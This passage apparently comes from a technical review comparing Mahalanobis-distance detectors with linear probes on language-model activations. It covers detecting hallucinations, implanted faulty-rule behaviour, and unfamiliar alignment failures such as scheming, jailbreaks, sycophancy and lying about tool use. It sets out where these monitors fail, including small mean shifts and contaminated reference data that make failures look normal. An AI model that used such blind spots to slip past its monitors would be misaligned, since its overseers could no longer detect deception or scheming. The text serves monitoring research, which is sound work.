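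The regression on distances also outperformed SAPLMA at finding false claims within longer texts from Mistral-7B. Its AUROC was 0.647, while SAPLMA was at chance with 0.489. A method based on the probabilities of the claim's words reached 0.716 without training on hidden states.

Neither result shows that distances beat a linear probe. SAPLMA is nonlinear and used one layer, while the regression used all of them. In tests by Lee and colleagues, SAPLMA had a mean AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.952 for a well-penalised logistic probe, so a tuned linear probe might have outperformed SAPLMA here too.

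The regression may have benefited from having very few weights to learn. It fits ten coefficients and an intercept, while a linear probe on one layer of Llama fits 4,096 weights. On most datasets, it did only slightly worse with 200 to 500 training answers than with thousands. But having few weights did not guarantee that it would transfer to a new dataset. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on the other datasets and tested on TruthfulQA, the variant with answer probabilities fell from 0.353 to 0.122, and SAPLMA fell from 0.112 to 0.009.

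### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Zabolotnyi and colleagues used both linear probes and Mahalanobis scores to predict the mistakes of fine-tuned classifiers, across five language models and seven tasks. The linear probes learned from examples labelled as correct or incorrect, while the Mahalanobis scores used only the task's own labels.

Across the 35 combinations of model and task, a linear probe on the last layer had an average rank of 6.0 among 13 methods, where 1 is best. The relative Mahalanobis distance ranked 6.7 and the minimum distance to a class mean ranked 9.1. The entropy of the classifier's output probabilities did better than all three, with an average rank of 3.2.

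These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows AUROCs for sorting posts into 20 newsgroups and for recognising 27 emotions in online comments.

| Model | Newsgroups, relative distance | Newsgroups, linear probe | Emotions, relative distance | Emotions, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.812 | 0.713 | 0.504 | 0.613 |
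| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.525 | 0.609 |
| RoBERTa | 0.844 | 0.765 | 0.536 | 0.621 |

On newsgroups, the relative distance also beat the last-layer probe for the fifth model, ELECTRA, by 0.844 to 0.788, although it used no error labels. The minimum distance did much worse on this task in the three larger models, at 0.53 to 0.64, so most of the relative distance's usefulness there depended on subtracting the variation that all topics share.

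On emotions, the relative distance was close to chance. One likely reason is that some comments are ambiguous. The classifiers chose the correct emotion for fewer than 40% of the comments, and a comment that could express either of two emotions may lie near both class means. Its distance then looks ordinary even though the classifier's answer is probably wrong.

Changing the layer affected a linear probe's rank more than replacing the probe with a relative distance did. Probes halfway through the model ranked 8.7, and those a quarter of the way through ranked 9.9, worse than the minimum distance from the last layers. Zabolotnyi and colleagues tried three learning rates for their linear probes but report no search over an L2 penalty, so their results may understate what a linear probe can do.

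### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison of fitting methods should give both probes the same examples from both classes. A comparison that tests how useful a one-class distance is also measures the effect of the linear probe's labels, so the linear probe's advantage should not be taken as evidence of a poor covariance estimate. Examples that share a question or dialogue should be in the same fold. Lee and colleagues used stratified folds, which balance the classes but don't by themselves keep related examples together.

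The penalties for LDA (α) and logistic regression (C) need equally careful tuning, for example by choosing both with held-out AUROC. The equivalence with ridge regression provides a check on the LDA results. Tuning only one method doesn't always determine which does better. In the few-shot comparison on E5-Mistral embeddings, LDA with a stabilised covariance beat a tuned linear probe in every setting.

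The layer for each method should also be chosen using only the training folds, or fixed in advance for both. Lee and colleagues report results at the layers where logistic regression did best, which may slightly favour it. Using the middle layer instead lowered logistic regression's mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.941, a drop about a third as large as LDA's deficit.

The comparison should also cover several sample sizes. HaluEval's 20,000 examples would allow fits on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 activations from the same source. If estimation error causes LDA's deficit, the gap should narrow as examples are added, and better covariance shrinkage should narrow it at the small sizes. Some of the gap should remain at 16,000 if the cause is the shape of the activation distribution.

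The test set has to be large enough to detect such changes. With 400 test examples per class and an AUROC near 0.95, the standard error is about 0.008. A gap of 0.03 would be distinguishable from noise at that size, but a gap of 0.01 could be noise. Using the same test examples and the same resamples for both probes gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since an unusually hard test set usually lowers both scores.

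## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without labelled examples

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples of both classes. A developer who worries about a failure that hasn't happened yet has no examples of it, only records of the model behaving normally. A Mahalanobis probe needs only those records. In published tests, its detection accuracy has ranged from near-perfect to chance, depending mostly on how far the failures move the activations.

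### Separating two classes and recognising neither

A linear probe can confidently assign an input to one of its two classes even if the input resembles neither, like the point (10, 10) in the earlier two-dimensional example. The probe's score, w·x + b, does not change when x moves perpendicular to w.

With only reference examples, a researcher also has no basis for choosing one direction w over another. Any linear score that ranks anomalies on one side of the reference mean high must rank those on the opposite side low. The squared distance ranks both high, but it is subject to the dilution described earlier.

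A developer without labelled failures can train a linear probe on labelled examples of something similar and hope that it also detects the failures. This probe is a fairer baseline for the Mahalanobis distance than a classifier trained on the failures themselves.

### Models that follow a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a rule that is sometimes wrong when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors had to flag the Bob-like prompts.

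The researchers fitted the detectors to trusted examples, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They tested the detectors on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. The table gives mean AUROCs over the datasets.

| Detector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
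| Mahalanobis distance on attributions | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Supervised probe for misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |
| Sensitivity to rephrased prompts | 0.506 | not reported |
| Quantum entropy (also uses unlabelled test data) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours, so it doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. Attributions estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

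Johnston and colleagues trained the misconception probe on generated misconceptions and correct statements, then applied it to the faulty-rule task. It scored 0.174 below the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so labels for a related problem helped less here than a good description of normal behaviour. Poor transfer by one probe doesn't show that all such probes would fail.

Quantum entropy did best on both models because it uses the unlabelled test data to look for the direction of the anomalies. It whitens the test activations with the covariance of the trusted activations, so directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data have a variance above 1. The score interpolates between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

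This works well when anomalies are common. If a share π of the unlabelled examples are anomalies at separation Δ, the whitened variance along the separating direction is 1 + π(1 − π)Δ². With Δ = 8, this variance is 17 when half the examples are anomalies but 1.6 when 1% are. With two examples per dimension, sampling noise alone can produce variances up to 2.9, so rare anomalies could easily go undetected.

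### What the averages hide

In an earlier round of these experiments on Mistral, the research group EleutherAI combined the Mahalanobis distances from all layers and got an average AUROC of 0.871. The AUROC was at least 0.988 on seven of the ten datasets, but the other three (sentiment, science questions and a test of logical inference) lowered the average.

On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on each arithmetic dataset and between 0.41 and 0.53 on each of the others. But Llama never learned the faulty rule properly on three of the non-arithmetic datasets, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, yet their overall averages match their per-dataset results only if those three are included. Excluding them would raise the average across detectors from about 0.71 to 0.80.

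The sentiment result is more worrying because Llama did learn the faulty rule, yet the average AUROC was still only 0.53. EleutherAI concluded in a later update that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

The choice of layer also matters, and a researcher without labelled anomalies can't use AUROC to make it. On modular addition, the Mahalanobis distance on Llama had an average AUROC of 0.867 across single layers and reached 1.000 at layer 10. Combining the layers gave 0.964 and didn't require picking the best one.

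Another problem is that the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. On the population dataset, EleutherAI plotted the activations of Mistral's layer 16 along the two directions in which they varied most. The first separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts. The second separated the trusted examples from normal test examples, possibly because the difficulty of a question depended on the size of the city. Both differences increase the Mahalanobis distance and so count as evidence of an anomaly.

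The science questions had a much larger shift. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples. The detectors' average AUROC on this dataset was 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama.

### Names as a shortcut

The original version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI reported that a different detector, based on the outputs of probes trained to predict the model's answers, reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. A detector could score this well just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice".

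The extra names were meant to stop detection from relying on recognising a name. Johnston and colleagues compared the versions with and without them, using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. The extra names made detection easier only on modular addition, and often made it much harder on the other datasets. Some of the original success therefore probably came from recognising a name.

The results may still depend partly on names. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so one can calculate AUROC separately for questions where the two rules agree and where they disagree. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. On Llama, it scored 0.750 and 0.712. The distance was thus detecting the Bob-like context, or the model's response to it, and it did no better when the model's answer was wrong.

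### Detection followed the distance between the means

Johnston and colleagues measured the separation between the two kinds of test prompt at each layer as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

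These limits are close to what dilution predicts. If the activations vary equally in every direction, S is approximately Δ²/d. With d = 4,096, as in both models, S = 0.01 corresponds to Δ = 6.4, where the known-parameter formula gives the one-class distance an AUROC of 0.63. S = 0.1 corresponds to Δ of about 20, where the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the agreement may be partly coincidental.

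The paper calls this quantity linear separability, but a linear probe can separate classes at values well below the range in which any detector did well. For example, a shift of Δ = 3 gives S = 0.002, where a linear probe with known parameters would have an AUROC of 0.98. It is more accurate to say that the detectors' performance depends on how far apart the class means are relative to the total variation.

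EleutherAI found an S-shaped relationship between this separation, which was lower in Llama than in Mistral, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance. The exceptions were a few Mistral layers on the population, subtraction and addition datasets, which had a fairly high AUROC despite low separation. This could be because the means in those layers differ along low-variance directions, as S does not account for how much the activations vary along the line between the means.

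### More flexible descriptions of normal activations

If the Gaussian assumption were the main obstacle, a more flexible model of the activations should help. EleutherAI tested two such models. Both were trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B rather than the fine-tuned versions and applied at layers 23 and 29.

A normalising flow is a neural network that learns an invertible transformation of the activations into a simple distribution with independent coordinates. The most direct anomaly score is the probability density of the transformed activation, with low density indicating an anomaly. This score did poorly, with a mean AUROC of 0.581, probably because fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved even normal activations away from the distribution the flow learned.

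Refitting a mean and covariance to the transformed trusted examples and scoring inputs by Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC to 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 from Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The scores were also very similar on each dataset.

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. EleutherAI scored each test example by counting its active features that had never been active on trusted examples, and this score had a mean AUROC of 0.737. A Mahalanobis distance that treated the features as uncorrelated reached 0.729.

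Very different detectors succeeded and failed on the same data. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new features. The correlation was only 0.60 when the local outlier factor was applied to attributions, but simply combining attributions with activations didn't improve detection.

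This is evidence that the Gaussian assumption didn't cause the failures on this task. A poor covariance estimate could still be the cause, because the trusted sets had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Two obvious modifications didn't help. Restricting the distance to the leading principal components lowered the average AUROC on Mistral from 0.871 to 0.796 in EleutherAI's earlier round. A simplified relative Mahalanobis distance did so poorly in preliminary tests that Johnston and colleagues dropped it.

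### Adding a distance to a safety classifier

A developer usually has labelled examples of some failures but not others, so it is natural to use a Mahalanobis distance alongside a supervised classifier. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on kinds of failure they had kept out of the training data.

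They first trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. To detect unfamiliar conversations, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe conversations. They also used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text's tokens are to a language model, this one trained on safe conversations. The combined score was

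guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This avoids using the unfamiliar failures for tuning.

The next table shows recall (the share of unsafe conversations flagged) with guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
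|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that evade safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The paper's headline result is that adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already caught 90.8%. On the seven unfamiliar test sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

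The improvement was between 5 and 8 points in five of the six models tested but only 0.4 points in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

No method tested on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma reached 20% on insecure code or either kind of deception about tools. Perplexity reduced some of the small gains from the Mahalanobis distance. In a conversation about tools, only a few tokens may be unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect, much as summing over 4,096 directions dilutes a shift in a single direction.

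### Which failures the distance helps with

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model along their leading principal components. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on test sets far from this line, such as insecure code. The test sets for sycophancy and attempts to control the user lay closer to the line and gained less.

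This makes sense, because the guard model's classifier measures position along the line, and the distance also responds to deviations from it. But the relative gains come from very low starting points. On insecure code, recall rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative improvement but leaves nearly all the failures undetected. Jailbreaks gained the most in percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

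The distance works mainly because the guard model's training had already shaped the activations. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the guard model's last-token activations raised average recall by 6.0 points. Last-token activations from the original pretrained model raised it by only 0.6 points, and averaging the guard model's activations over tokens raised it by 0.5. Fitting the Gaussian requires no examples of unsafe conversations, but the guard model that produced the most useful activations was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples.

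More varied labels could help more than either detector. Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on six of the seven test sets at a time and measured recall on the one left out. Recall averaged 51.8% over the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Much of the gain came from scheming, where recall reached 81.6%, and from the two sets about tools, which resemble each other. On jailbreaks, the original guard model with both detectors had higher recall, at 70.0% compared with 61.2%. Both approaches missed almost all of the insecure code.

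### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

The 1% false alarm rate in these tests applies only to familiar safe conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance instead.

When they added just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the distance-based monitor flagged only 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the unsafe test sets. So few examples can have a large effect because the covariance had previously recorded almost no variation in that direction. Suppose m new examples share an offset from the mean of n reference examples, with squared distance Δ². Adding them increases the variance along the offset, and its squared distance falls to about

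Δ² / (1 + mΔ²/n),

which can never exceed n/m. With 40,000 reference conversations and 20 Swahili ones, the limit is 2,000, however large the distance was before. Ordinary squared distances in this study ranged from about 2,500 to 10,000, so an extra 2,000 no longer stands out as much.

The same calculation applies to contaminated reference data. If the data includes 20 unnoticed examples of a failure that share an offset, later examples of that failure will look more normal.

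### A handful of positive examples

A developer may have only a few labelled failures but a large amount of normal data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how best to train probes in this situation. They used activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to detect spam emails and from Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers.

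One experiment compared training on a small, equal number of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The linear probes gave the positives extra weight so that the negatives wouldn't dominate the fit.

With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The extra negatives also helped less on new data. On text-message spam, probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails gained only 0.012 in AUROC, and their recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

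Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Multiplying the number of positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text.

None of the probes in this study used a covariance matrix, and the researchers leave LDA to future work. LDA should suit the problem, because it can estimate the covariance from the negatives and needs the positives only to estimate one mean. Suppose the covariance and the reference mean are known and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The mean of m positives has sampling noise with squared length of about d/m in whitened coordinates, so the resulting direction has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

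Δ² / √(Δ² + d/m).

The table converts this into AUROC for d = 4,096, with the one-class distance for comparison.

| Positive examples | Δ = 3 | Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-class distance) | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Three positives improve greatly on the one-class distance when the separation is 8, but add little when it is 3. Even one positive helps slightly in both cases, because it points roughly in the right direction. Real results would be worse, since 1,750 negatives are too few to estimate the covariance without shrinkage. The calculation also assumes that all failures are of one kind. A probe trained on known failures could miss a new one that moves activations in a different direction, which a one-class distance might still detect.

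### Using the covariance without inverting it

A developer who trains a linear probe on known failures also needs to know whether the probe will work on other kinds of data. Comparing its direction with that of a second probe trained on the new data can be misleading, because two probes can point in very different directions and still rank examples almost identically.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose comparing the weight vectors w_A and w_B with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

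w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the total covariance of the new data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same examples.

Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, which suggests that they are almost exact opposites. But if the activations are uncorrelated along the two directions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine similarity is +0.98, because the activations barely vary along the second direction, where the probes' weights differ.

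This formula contains Σ, whereas the Mahalanobis distance contains Σ⁻¹. The two are consistent because whitening the activations turns a probe's weights w into Σ^(1/2)w, and the similarity is the ordinary cosine between two probes' transformed weights.

The correlation between two probes is much easier to estimate than a Mahalanobis distance because it doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix. The distance divides by variances, so an error in a very small one can make it badly wrong. The same error barely changes the correlation, which multiplies by variances instead. For two fixed probes, a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.05, even in thousands of dimensions.

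Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained logistic probes on several kinds of truthful and untruthful statements in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC on the new data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. For example, ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for two pairs of datasets with transfer AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.60.

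In a follow-up study, Ying and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.93 across several models, layers and subjects. They also explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Suppose that the probe trained on the new data separates its two classes almost perfectly. Its score is then practically the class label, so the similarity is the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the label. For equal classes, this correlation is

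s / √(4 + s²),

where s is the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data. If its scores are Gaussian within each class, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both curves flatten as s grows, and the flattening largely cancels when one is plotted against the other. At s = 1, the similarity is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76. At s = 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both points lie close to the line AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity.

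The measure still requires labelled examples from the new data to train the second probe. A researcher could use those labels to measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the second direction with an unsupervised method instead, but they leave this to future work.

Replacing the second probe, a logistic one, with a difference-in-means probe lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. The derivation assumes a direction close to Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means. Logistic regression can approximate that direction without inverting a matrix, but the difference-in-means probe uses δ alone, which can be far from it.
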